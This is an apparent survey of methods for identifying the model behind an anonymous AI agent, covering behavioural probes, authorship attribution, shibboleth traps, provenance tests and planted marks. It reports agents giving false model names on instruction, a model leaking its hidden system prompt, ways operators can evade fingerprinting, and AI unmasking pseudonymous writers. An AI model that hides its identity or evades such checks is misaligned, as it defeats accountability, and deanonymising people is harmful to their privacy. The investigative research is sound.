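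| Verifying an edit | Repair a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces | The instructions also ask the agent to run the tests and report the result |
| Recovering from a failure | Run the tests, then repair a function that checks whether a number is even | The first test run stops with a temporary error |
| Resolving a conflict | Make a function trim usernames and put them in lower case, without changing the tests | One of the tests requires capital letters to stay |

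In three runs of the first job, three models made the same repair in different ways. DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it. MiniMax M3 explained its steps as it went, looked at where else the code used the function, and ran the tests.

Wang and colleagues turn the six runs into one list of 272 numbers. Of these, 144 describe individual runs, for example, whether the agent tested its last edit, or whether it retried after the temporary error without looking for the cause. The other 128 are averages and spreads over all six runs. Fifteen such lists make up a model's reference.

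A new agent's score against a model is based on the distance d between the agent's list and each of the model's reference lists, after the reference lists are moved closer to that model's average. The distance gives less weight to habits that vary from run to run and avoids double-counting habits that usually occur together. The score is the logarithm of the average of exp(−d²/8). A reference list at distance 2 adds 0.61 to the sum being averaged, while one at distance 6 adds only 0.01, so the score depends mostly on the closest lists.

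Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families in three harnesses, with separate references for each harness. In the open-set test, they stored references for 16 models, used four others to tune the detector, and held back the last four to test it. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often they named a known model correctly and how often they recognised an unknown one as unknown.

| Harness | Closed-set, LIDAR | Closed-set, LLMmap | Known models named correctly | Unknown models wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy |
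|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.39% | 44.58% | 75.83% | 15.00% | 80.42% |
| OpenHands | 98.89% | 56.67% | 70.83% | 11.67% | 79.58% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.30% | 56.11% | 72.96% | 12.33% | 80.32% |

The last three columns show LIDAR's open-set results. LLMmap did much worse on this test, wrongly accepting 90% to 100% of the unknown models, although its detector did not use the four tuning models. LIDAR's open-set scores are lower than CAPTA's, but the tests were different. Every unknown model in the LIDAR test had siblings on file, and four models is a small sample for estimating an error rate. When Wang and colleagues used most of the tuning data to build the detector and little to set its threshold, they wrongly accepted only 2.5% of the unknown models but named just 59% of the known ones.

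The job in which the instructions conflicted with the tests was the most useful, and leaving it out lowered closed-set accuracy by about seven percentage points. Using only the first version of each job lowered accuracy by about the same amount, though part of that loss may come from having three runs to compare instead of six.

The separate references limit where an investigator can use LIDAR. The same model behaves differently in different harnesses, so Wang and colleagues ran each harness on their own computer and treated only the model service as unknown. A customer who hires a coding agent on a marketplace has less control, because the operator chooses the harness and may deliver only the finished code. Wang and colleagues have not tested LIDAR on unknown harnesses, or on agents that use several models for different steps. LIDAR suits an investigator who can connect the suspect's model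 service to a standard harness, as a customer of a reseller can.

### Probes written for the agent at hand

Fixed probes are conspicuous. An agent that gives medical advice would not normally be asked to repair code, and its operator may have told it to turn down unrelated requests. Li and colleagues therefore have a language model write questions on the agent's subject. Each question, such as a request to compare two products for a customer with particular needs, should lead to one stable line of reasoning but leave room for differences in wording.

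AdaptPrint then works from the agent's reply, because a hidden system prompt may have shaped it. Li and colleagues tested the idea on four small open models, collecting 50 replies from each and measuring how probable every reply was under all four. A reply was generally most probable under the model that had written it. To identify an agent, they compare its replies with those of the candidate models. They ask the candidates the same question, have them continue the agent's reply, and ask a follow-up question about it.

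With 27 candidate models and 18 system prompts, Li and colleagues' method ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points better than the baseline. The right model was among the top five 92.1% of the time, so the method can produce a shortlist for closer tests. But because the comparison starts from the agent's reply, an investigator has to question all the candidates again for every new suspect, and cannot test for a model that its developer has withdrawn.

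### Naming Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models, with no statement of who had made it. It was free to use for a week, and members of the public tried that month to identify it.

*神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*, an article by 李 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes a test report that Ben Davis, an independent researcher, published the next day. Much of the evidence came from token counts. A tokenizer divides the input into tokens, and model services usually tell customers how many tokens each request used. On each of 25 prompts, Ox Alpha's count was exactly 75 higher than that of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This suggests that the two models use the same tokenizer and that a fixed hidden text was added to Ox Alpha's prompts.

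The video tests gave stronger evidence. For four test videos, Ox Alpha used exactly as many tokens as Z.ai's GLM-5V-Turbo, while MiMo v2.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max, from other Chinese companies, handled video differently. Like GLM-5V, Ox Alpha also did not accept audio. Davis was "99% certain" that it belonged to the GLM-5 series.

DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* describes how a search-marketing firm reached the same answer by questioning the model. The firm asked how many words the previous message contained. While counting, the model copied out its hidden system prompt, 56 words that told it to identify itself only as "ox-alpha". That is roughly 75 tokens, which could explain the constant difference that Davis measured. When the firm sent the prompt back as an ordinary message, the model rejected the "false identity" and identified itself as GLM, made by Z.ai. Models often name the wrong maker, so this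 alone would have been weak evidence. The firm also tested how well a standard compression program shrank the model's writing together with that of known models, and GLM was again the closest match.

*What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* passed on a report that the model used an OpenAI tokenizer, which wrongly moved speculation towards Microsoft. Z.ai released the model as GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). The next day, Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* reported the company's confirmation.

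Davis had identified the right developer and series but was wrong about the model itself. Ox Alpha produced text at nearly the same speed as GLM-5V-Turbo, so Davis guessed that it was about the same size, with 744 billion weights, 40 billion of them active at a time. The released model had 320 billion weights, 18 billion of them active. Davis had also thought it was a next-generation model, but it was a variant of GLM-5.3.

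*Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026), which used token counts on an earlier anonymous model, had warned that the counts identify only a "tokenizer family", because developers tend to keep a tokenizer for a long time. In August nobody outside Z.ai could have had a reference labelled GLM-5.3-Flash, so a comparison could at most find its nearest relatives. Token counts are also available only to customers who buy access to a model, and an agent that sells finished work doesn't have to reveal them.

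## Identifying an agent from what it writes and does unprompted

An agent that sells finished work may never have to answer an investigator's questions, but it still leaves records, such as the reports it delivers, its messages to customers, its clicks on marketplace pages and the commands it runs on someone else's server. An investigator can compare these with records of known models, but cannot control the agent's tasks. Two agents running the same model may write differently because one sells poetry and the other tax advice.

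### Naming the developer from one text

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave five models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, with no list of candidates and no web search. The texts were short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. The table shows how often each of the five judging models was right.

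| Judge | Right developer, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right developer, for texts from the other eight | Right exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The judges had no references, so they relied on what they had learned in training about how each developer's models write. The better judges described the models in similar ways. They said that GPT hedges its claims and drops the comma before "and" in a list, that Claude treats opposing views charitably and puts spaces around its dashes, and that Gemini uses many adjectives and invents named sources for its news articles.

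Exact versions are harder to identify because a judge can only recognise a model whose writing was common before the judge's training ended. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half the texts by the three oldest models, all released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 identified one of 1,792 texts from the 2026 models correctly. The judges usually named an older model from the same developer. An operator who returns under a new name will often be using a recent model, so this method is unlikely to identify the exact version.

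Newer open-weight models caused a different error. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax M3 to GPT. A judge that doesn't recognise a model may fall back on a famous name, which Desai and colleagues think explains most of the open-model texts attributed to Claude. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are exceptions, because the judges found Claude's dry wit in their texts and much less of it in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 to Moonshot. Desai and colleagues suspect distillation, since a model trained on Claude's answers can pick up Claude's style.

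These errors can create false links between agents. If a marketplace bans an agent that ran Kimi K3 and its investigator records the model as Claude, an honest newcomer that runs Claude would appear to match the banned agent. The error could also be common. If a marketplace had equal numbers of texts from Claude, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, nearly two thirds of the texts that such a judge attributed to Claude would come from the other two models.

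### Training a classifier on each family's writing

An investigator can also train a classifier on texts whose source is known. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) take an open language model and train a small set of extra weights for each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama), so that each set makes the model better at predicting that family's writing. Their method, ATLAS, measures how probable each token of a new text is under each set of weights and picks the family that fits best.

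Multiplying the probabilities would give unusual tokens too much influence. Suppose nine tokens each have a probability of 0.2 under GPT and 0.1 under Claude, while a tenth, perhaps a rare name, has 0.0001 under GPT and 0.1 under Claude. The nine tokens favour GPT by 512 to 1, but the tenth favours Claude by 1,000 to 1 and reverses the result. ATLAS instead divides each token's probability under one family by its probability under a rival, and caps the ratio at 1. With only these two families, GPT would average 0.90 over the ten tokens and Claude 0.55, so ATLAS would choose GPT.

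Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on about 150,000 texts and tested it on texts of 90 to 220 words. It identified the right model family 99.7% of the time when the subjects and model versions were the same as in training. Accuracy was 98.0% on new kinds of text written under a different system prompt, 84.3% on newer versions, and 74.3% when both changed. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. An investigator therefore has to keep collecting texts from new versions, even to identify a family.

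Ko and colleagues also tested ATLAS on models distilled from known teachers. It identified the right teacher every time, even when students of the same teacher had different base models. Comparing weights instead matches a distilled model to the base model its developer started from. The two tests can therefore lead to different parents for the same agent, and both can be correct.

### Identifying the model from a conversation

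Customers of a chat agent see several replies, which give more evidence than one text. White and colleagues identified the base model from a few turns of conversation with 98% accuracy. They had a "detective" agent, running a small Qwen model, hold 240,000 conversations on 70 subjects such as customer support and negotiation. The agents it talked to ran six base models under 40 system prompts. A simple classifier compared their replies by word choice, character sequences, punctuation and length. It distinguished even the closely related GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B 95% of the time.

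The conversations contained no trick questions, so an operator reading them would have little reason for suspicion. But the detective agent chose the subjects and steered the conversation, which a marketplace reading old messages cannot do. The test was also closed-set, with only six models, and White and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on conversations from the same collection. They needed about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and system prompt. They did not measure its accuracy on real airline assistants or scammers, because nobody outside those operations knew which models the agents used. For those agents, they tested only whether two conversations came from the same source, which is a separate problem from identifying the model.

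*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a live platform that agents' writing is distinctive. The study looked at Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents write the posts, and found individual agents easier to tell apart by their writing than human Reddit users. This is partly because some agents have unusual styles and post a great deal. One wrote 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks, while the busiest Reddit user in the sample wrote 216. Goyal and colleagues had no information about the model or prompt behind any account, so the differences may come from the owners' instructions as much as from the models.

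### Clicks, scrolls and pauses

A website can record what a visiting agent does even if the agent writes nothing. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same harness, which showed them screenshots of a browser and carried out their clicks and typing. The agents answered questions on Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon. A small script in each page recorded and timed every click, scroll, key press and page change.

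Lugoloobi and colleagues calculated 41 features from each session. Some describe timing, such as the wait before the first action and whether the agent slows down in the second half. Others describe behaviour, such as how far the agent scrolls, how spread out its clicks are, and how often it presses keys like Enter rather than typing text. A classifier built from many small decision trees then used these features to predict which of the 14 models had produced the session.

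They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a model's sessions and seldom assigns other models' sessions to it. The best result was 97%, for Qwen3.5-27B on one of the Wikipedia tasks. The average over all models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task, and the weakest result was 45%. The classifier needs a fairly long visit. Its average score was 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, close to the 75% it reached with complete sessions.

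The results were much weaker when the conditions changed between training and testing.

| What differed between training and test | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73–79% |
| Another task on the same website | 41–56% |
| Another website | 26–30% |
| Another harness, with six models | 10–21% |
| Nothing, with sessions from both harnesses in training, six models | 74–81% |

A classifier trained on one harness was no more useful on the other than guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time with six models. Adding sessions from both harnesses to the training data solved the problem only for harnesses the investigator already knew about.

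Recognising an unknown model was also difficult. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of the references in turn and measured how well the classifier separated its sessions from those of the models on file. Most models scored just above 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one task. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on average the easiest model to identify when it was on file, scored below 0.5 on three of the four tasks. On those tasks, its sessions fitted the known models better than those models' own sessions did. A site with no reference for Seed could therefore confidently mistake it for another model.

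Timing was the most useful evidence, so an operator might be able to hide a model by adding random pauses. This worked against a classifier trained on normal sessions, but after Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained it on sessions with pauses, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on what the agents did. Timing may also depend on the computer that runs the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the software that served three models and still got scores of 83% to 84%, but they did not vary the hardware or its location.

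### Services that require a written record

The owner of a server can prompt a visiting agent to write something that helps identify it. Pasquini and colleagues call this a shibboleth trap, after the biblical story in which people gave themselves away by how they pronounced a word. In their tests, the agents were attackers, and each trap was a fake service with something worth stealing.

One trap is a server that appears to hold passwords and keys for electricity substations. To get them, the agent must first state which model it uses, in a field that looks like part of the connection procedure. It must then write an operators' log entry, a risk assessment and a note on undoing the change. The server rejects very short or repeated texts. Another trap imitates an office that approves technical changes and requires a plan, a notice to the control room and similar documents.

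Pasquini and colleagues classify the wording in four steps:

1. They count the sequences of two to five characters in each text, giving more weight to sequences that are rare in other texts.
2. They average the counts over everything the agent wrote in the session.
3. They subtract the average for all known models, so that only the differences between models remain.
4. They compare the result with a stored template for each model, which is the average of a few earlier sessions, and pick the nearest.

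Adding a new model takes only a few recorded sessions and no retraining. However, the comparison always returns the nearest template, so it misidentifies any model that has no template.

They tested 15 models in several harnesses, with seven kinds of attack. Using the stated name and the wording together, they identified the right model in about 91% of sessions on the server trap and 92% on the office trap. The stated name alone was right 88% and 90% of the time. The wording alone was right 45% and 54% of the time, although the right model was among the top three in 67% and 78% of sessions. Accuracy from wording varied between models, at 81% for Grok 4.6 and 21% for GLM-5.3.

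In about a third of the sessions, the agent gave at least one false name, often that of a retired model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 5 gave six such names in one session before its own. The best rule for identifying the agent was to take the first valid name that was not on a list of common false ones. When Pasquini and colleagues instead hid an instruction in the service telling agents to report their model, none of 30 sessions produced a true name, and the agents recognised the trick.

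An operator who knows about the traps can tell the agent to lie. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on the office trap by giving six models a false name and telling them never to reveal their real one. The agents gave the false name in 92% of sessions, so the stated name was right only 8% of the time, down from 95%. The combined method did no better because it accepted any plausible name. The agents' wording still identified the right model 77% of the time, compared with 81% without the instruction.

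Pasquini and colleagues then changed the rule to accept a stated name only if that model had a template on file, and otherwise to go by the wording. This raised accuracy from 8% to 79%, but all three false names in the test belonged to models without templates. An operator would defeat the new rule by telling an agent to call itself Kimi K3, which had a template. An investigator who suspects deception would do better to ignore the stated name. The 77% may also be optimistic, since it comes from six models and a single kind of attack, and the references covered the same trap, harnesses and tasks as the test.

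Attackers also leave evidence in the commands they run. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, that identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions from shell commands alone. It chose among only seven models, one per family, all performing the same attack.

### What would work on an ordinary marketplace

The methods differ in how much they need to observe and in what they need on file.

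| Method | What the investigator observes | References needed | What it identifies | Accuracy in closed-set tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model as judge (Desai and colleagues) | One story, article or opinion piece | None | Developer | 98% or more for three developers with the best judges, at most 35% for the others |
| ATLAS (Ko and colleagues) | 90 to 220 words | About 30,000 texts per family | Family, out of five | 74% to 99.7% |
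| Conversation (White and colleagues) | A few turns | About 1,000 conversations per model and system prompt | Exact model, out of six | 98% |
| Shibboleth trap, wording only (Pasquini and colleagues) | Several short documents | A few sessions per model on the same trap | Exact model, out of 15 | 45% to 54% |
| Page actions (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | About 100 events | 75 to 150 sessions per model on the same site and harness | Exact model, out of 14 | About 72% (F1) |

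The accuracies are not directly comparable, because choosing among five families is easier than choosing among 15 exact models. On one task, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the average score fell from 97% with two candidate models to 78% with 14.

The easiest method is to read an agent's deliveries, since a marketplace already has them. A frontier model can first check whether an AI wrote the text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. A frontier model could then suggest which developer's model wrote the text, which might be enough to rule out a suspected link. If the banned agent clearly wrote like Gemini and the newcomer clearly writes like GPT, they probably run different models. A match in style is much weaker evidence that two agents are the same, because many unrelated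 agents use the same developer's models.

A marketplace could also use the main idea of the shibboleth traps without deception, by requiring every seller to write a short delivery note before it releases payment. All agents would then write the same kind of document, and the marketplace could collect reference notes from known models. The payment would motivate the agent to write the note, as the passwords motivate an attacker in the traps. However, sellers would know about the requirement, and a careful operator could write the note by hand or with another model. Nobody has tested such a requirement on honest sellers.

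Page actions would help less. The marketplace could collect references by running known models on its own site, but operators choose their own harnesses, and many agents would use an API instead of clicking through pages. The classifier also performs poorly on models for which it has no references. A marketplace might reasonably use it to decide which newcomers to question further.

### Risks to human writers and to agents' users

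The same tools can identify people. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, but the model named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% for users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same community over the past year. When it reported at least 25% confidence on the public texts, it was right 87% of the time, so someone using it to unmask writers could tell which answers were likely to be right.

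People can do little to stop models from identifying them by their writing. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models that have already learned from them. Having an AI rewrite Reddit comments to disguise their style lowered Opus 5.5's success at identifying who wrote them only from 16.8% to 10.4%. A marketplace that asked a model who had written each delivery could therefore expose a human freelancer who works under a pseudonym.

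White and colleagues warn that an unusual system prompt could also identify the owner of a personal assistant. They recommend using their methods only on public commercial services and suspected large-scale abuse. Investigators should record why they began and stop if a conversation reveals private information.

For agents' users, the danger comes from hostile websites, which can record an agent's actions without giving any sign of it. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe several ways to exploit this. A site can choose attacks that work on the identified model, or serve that model pages designed to use up as many paid tokens as possible. It can also show false information to one model and normal pages to everyone else, so an auditor whose agent runs a different model would find nothing wrong.

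## Recognising a model after fine-tuning, compression or merging

If a banned agent runs on an open model, its operator can change the model's weights as well as its name. The operator might fine-tune the model on a few thousand insurance letters, quantize it to save memory, or merge it with another model. In most of the tests described so far, the suspect ran the same weights as a model on file. An altered model has no exact match on file, so the investigator has to ask whether it derives from a known model, and whether text answers alone can show this.

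Resemblance alone doesn't show that a suspect model was derived from a known one. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so unrelated models give many of the same answers. A test has to show that the suspect resembles the known model more than unrelated models do.

### Why fine-tuning leaves traces

Fine-tuning usually adjusts a working model for a narrow purpose. A model fine-tuned on insurance letters, for example, should continue a sentence about beekeeping almost as it did before.

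Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measured how closely fine-tuned models still resemble the pretrained models they came from. They collected more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and compared each fine-tuned model with all the pretrained ones in its group. The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases for models with one to four billion weights, and 89% for smaller ones. An operator could remove the resemblance by training for much longer on more varied text, but this would cost nearly as much as training a new model.

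### Counting identical answers

The test that Nikolić and colleagues built on this finding needs only text from each model:

1. The investigator draws short prompts at random and avoids those with an obvious continuation. "To be or not to" is useless because almost every model continues with "be".
2. They put every prompt to the suspect, to the known model and to several control models, which are models of a similar kind that are certainly not the suspect's ancestors.
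3. They record only the first token of each answer. If the answers vary, they repeat the prompt and take the most frequent token.
4. They count how often the suspect agrees with the known model and with each control.
5. They check whether the agreement with the known model is higher than the agreement with every control by more than chance would explain.

The counts in the following example are invented. An investigator puts 1,000 prompts to a suspect, a known model and three controls.

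| Model compared with the suspect | Same first token | Known model's lead | Probability of such a lead by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known model | 412 | | |
| Control A | 322 | 90 | 0.0015% |
| Control B | 340 | 72 | 0.04% |
| Control C | 365 | 47 | 1.6% |

The last column comes from a z-test, which divides the difference between two rates by the amount that such differences typically vary by chance. For control C, the rates are 0.412 and 0.365, with an average of 0.3885:

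z = (0.412 − 0.365) ÷ √(2 × 0.3885 × 0.6115 ÷ 1,000) = 2.16

If the two true rates were equal, a z of 2.16 or more would occur 1.6% of the time.

Each extra control adds another chance of a false alarm, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the overall risk to 5%. With three controls, the smallest probability must be below 1.7% (5% ÷ 3), the next below 2.5% (5% ÷ 2), and the largest below 5%. All three probabilities in the example pass, so the investigator reports a match. If control C had agreed with the suspect 380 times, its probability would have been 7%, and the test would have been inconclusive.

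The investigator could then extend the test to 3,000 prompts. If the agreement rates stayed at 41.2% and 38.0%, the probability would fall to 0.6% and the match would pass. But a larger test also picks up small resemblances unrelated to descent, such as those between models trained on similar text. Nikolić and colleagues saw both effects. With 1,000 prompts or fewer, about 95% of the matches they reported were correct. With 3,000, they found 80% to 90% of the real descendants, and 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct.

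These figures come from tests in which any of the pretrained models could have been the parent. When Nikolić and colleagues tested one named parent, nearly all the reported matches were correct. That test is closer to the situation of a marketplace that suspects a particular banned agent.

Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, 55% of the reported matches were correct among the larger models, which were all general-purpose, but fewer than 10% were correct among the more varied small models. Two independent medical models may agree often because both specialise in medicine, and general-purpose controls would make their agreement look like descent. The opposite error occurs if one of the controls is an undisclosed descendant of the known model, because its high agreement hides the real match.

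Thousands of sentence fragments would also look odd to an agent that sells company summaries. Nikolić and colleagues cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to about 500, with no loss of accuracy, by choosing those on which the known models disagreed most. The two most similar pretrained models gave the same first token on 64% of random prompts but only 16% of the chosen ones.

### Comparing how answers change

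Unrelated models can give the same answer simply because it is a good answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how each model's answers change when a question changes slightly.

Shao and colleagues start their argument with a single unit of a neural network, which turns an input x into the output f(Wx + K), where W and K are weights and f is a fixed curve. Someone who sees only the output has to work back through f, which loses information about W. But the rate at which the output changes with x is W × f′(Wx + K), where f′ is the slope of the curve, so W appears directly as a factor. Using some simplifying approximations, they prove that for a single unit this rate carries at least four times as much information about W as the output does.

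The ZeroPrint method measures how a model's answers change when some words in a prompt are replaced with similar ones. It replaces words because text, unlike a number, cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Shao and colleagues ask a model to complete two pieces of computer code and four altered versions of each, repeating every request 20 times for a total of 200 answers. A separate program turns the prompts and answers into lists of numbers, which they use to estimate a matrix that predicts how the answer changes for any given change in the prompt. This matrix is the model's fingerprint, and two models match if their matrices are similar enough.

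*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the matrix and compares the changes directly. It starts from four pieces of code and makes four altered versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. This gives 16 changes per model, again from 200 answers. Before comparing two models, it subtracts each model's average change from each of its 16 changes. This removes reactions that unrelated models might share, such as adding a remark about spelling whenever words are misspelt.

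Han and colleagues measure success partly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair of models scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. SetPrint scored 0.776. The score fell to 0.494 when they shuffled one model's changes, so that they were no longer comparing answers to the same altered question. SetPrint scored 0.755 without subtracting the average.

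### Questions built from the known model's decisions

An investigator who has the known model's weights can look for questions that it answers in an unusual but stable way. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, do this with multiple-choice questions. (Their method shares its name with the unrelated study by Krishna and Jain.) They start from 3,000 questions in a public knowledge test and keep 40 that meet these conditions:

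- The known model chooses the same answer even when the options appear in a different order.
- It prefers that answer by a wide margin, so a little further training is unlikely to change the choice.
- The answer is wrong, and an unrelated model seldom chooses it.

The last condition matters because good models agree on correct answers whether or not they are related, so a shared mistake that few other models make is better evidence of descent. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same answer as its instruction-tuned descendant 32 times and the same answer as the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B 21 times. On the 40 selected questions, it agreed with its descendant 39 times and with Qwen3-1.7B 10 times.

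*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead identifies a model by its slight preferences between pairs of tokens. For each of 300 pairs, the method, LLMPrint, searches for a string of characters that, when added to the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", makes the known model slightly prefer one token to the other. There is no particular reason to expect an unrelated model to share such a narrow preference. The search also keeps both tokens much more probable than the rest of the vocabulary, so that they remain likely answers after further training.

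To test a suspect, Hu and colleagues repeat each of the 300 prompts 100 times and note which token of the pair appears more often. They then compare how often the suspect agrees with the known model with how often unrelated models do. They tested this on 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized variants of five open models. Depending on the original model, they recognised 87% to 96% of the fine-tuned variants and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones, and wrongly matched at most 1.5% of the unrelated models. Most of the fine-tuned variants they missed had lost considerable ability. Those from Mistral-7B, for example, scored about 20% lower than the original on standard benchmarks.

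### Why the same methods score so differently

Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested several of these methods on 770 pairs of models, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The table lists the results and what each method requires.

| Method | What the suspect has to answer | What the investigator needs from the known model | AUROC | Related pairs found at 1% false positives |
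|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 40 multiple-choice questions, each in four orders | Token scores | 0.967 | 87.8% |
| LLMmap | 8 fixed probes | Text answers | 0.665 | 10.2% |
| ZeroPrint | 200 code completions | Text answers | 0.617 | 19.4% |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Hundreds or thousands of fragments | Text answers | 0.556 | 19.4% |
| LLMPrint | 300 prompts, 100 times each | Weights | 0.516 | 7.1% |

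LLMPrint and the test of Nikolić and colleagues were little better than guessing here, although both had done well in their developers' own trials. Much of the difference comes from the format of the prompts. A pretrained model continues raw text, while a chat model normally receives each message inside a template that marks who is speaking. Zhang, Safronov and Martin used the recommended format for each model, so the two models in a pair often received the same question in different formats. When they sent raw text to every model instead, the test of Nikolić and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. Stemma still found more of the related pairs at a 1% false positive rate (89.8%, against 81.6% for the best other method).

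An agent for hire puts every customer's message into a template and adds its own system prompt, and the customer cannot turn this off. The results with mixed formats therefore better indicate what a marketplace should expect. Stemma's multiple-choice answers are less affected because the investigator only has to read which option the agent chose. But Stemma still depends on a public question set, so an operator who knew this could train the model to answer such questions differently. LLMPrint has a similar weakness, since operators who obtained its exact prompts and token pairs could train their models to escape detection completely.

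### Results on LeaFBench

LeaFBench lets researchers compare fingerprinting methods fairly on a common set of 149 model instances, made from seven pretrained models that include versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. An instance is one configuration of a model, so the same weights can appear in several instances. The benchmark covers 13 kinds of alteration, including fine-tuning, quantization, merging, distillation and the addition of retrieved documents.

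Han and colleagues published results for 13 source models from the benchmark. They took the figures for *REEF* and LLMmap from Shao and colleagues.

| Method | What the investigator compares | AUROC | Related pairs found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REEF* | Activations, which requires both models' weights | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| LLM DNA, with a trained classifier | Text answers | 0.806 | 29.2% |
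| SetPrint | Changes in text answers | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| ZeroPrint | Changes in text answers | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| LLMmap | Text answers | 0.632 | 25.3% |

At a threshold that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a hundred, SetPrint finds two in five related pairs. A suspect that SetPrint does not match could therefore easily still be a descendant. AUROC alone can mislead, because the table shows that LLM DNA has a higher AUROC than SetPrint but finds fewer related pairs at the strict threshold. Performance at that threshold matters more to a marketplace that wants to avoid accusing honest newcomers.

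These results are far below the 98% to 99% that researchers have reported for unaltered models, partly because the task is harder. The tests on unaltered models were closed-set, and their references came from the same weights that the suspect ran. On LeaFBench, the investigator has answers from the source model only, the suspect's weights and instructions may both have changed, and the test must also reject unrelated models. The number of answers also limits accuracy. When Shao and colleagues used 14 altered versions of each question instead of four, which tripled the number of answers, ZeroPrint's AUROC rose from 0.720 to 0.778.

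Inspecting the weights still works much better, since the spectral comparison found nearly all the related pairs on this benchmark. Stemma was tested on a different set of models, so its results do not show how it would rank here.

### Planted marks

*Hey, That's My Model!* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem of Microsoft, 2026) describes Chain & Hash, a method for planting marks in a model. The developer writes ten secret questions and a list of 256 ordinary replies, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt", then fine-tunes the model to give a particular reply to each question. To check a suspect model, the developer asks it the ten questions, and at least two correct replies count as a match.

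A hash function assigns a reply to each question. It turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. For each question, the developer hashes the question together with the full set of questions and the list of replies, and the last part of the number selects one of the 256 replies. This prevents someone from putting ten odd questions to an unrelated model, writing down its replies and later presenting them as a planted mark, because a claimant cannot choose the replies and changing any one question reselects all of them.

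An unmarked model is unlikely to pass by chance. Russinovich and colleagues found that unmarked models give the required reply to a question less than once in 1,000 times. Ten questions contain 45 possible pairs, so the probability of at least two chance matches is about 45 × (1/1,000)², or 4.5 in 100,000. If the model always picked at random from the list, each reply would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching, and the probability would still be about 1 in 1,500. A marked model that gives each required reply 90% of the time passes more than 99.99% of the time.

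However, the small probability applies to one set of questions chosen in advance. A dishonest claimant could keep trying new sets on an unrelated model, and would expect about one in 22,000 to pass. A marketplace should therefore accept only marks that the developer registered before the dispute. In SimPrint, the method proposed in *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the developer deposits a hash of the secret with a timestamping service before releasing the model.

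### How well the marks survive

Russinovich and colleagues planted a mark in Llama-3-8B and fine-tuned the model on general instructions and then on medical conversations. Afterwards, two or three questions were enough for a 99% chance of getting two correct replies. Storing the weights of marked models as eight-bit numbers weakened the marks by less than 2.5%.

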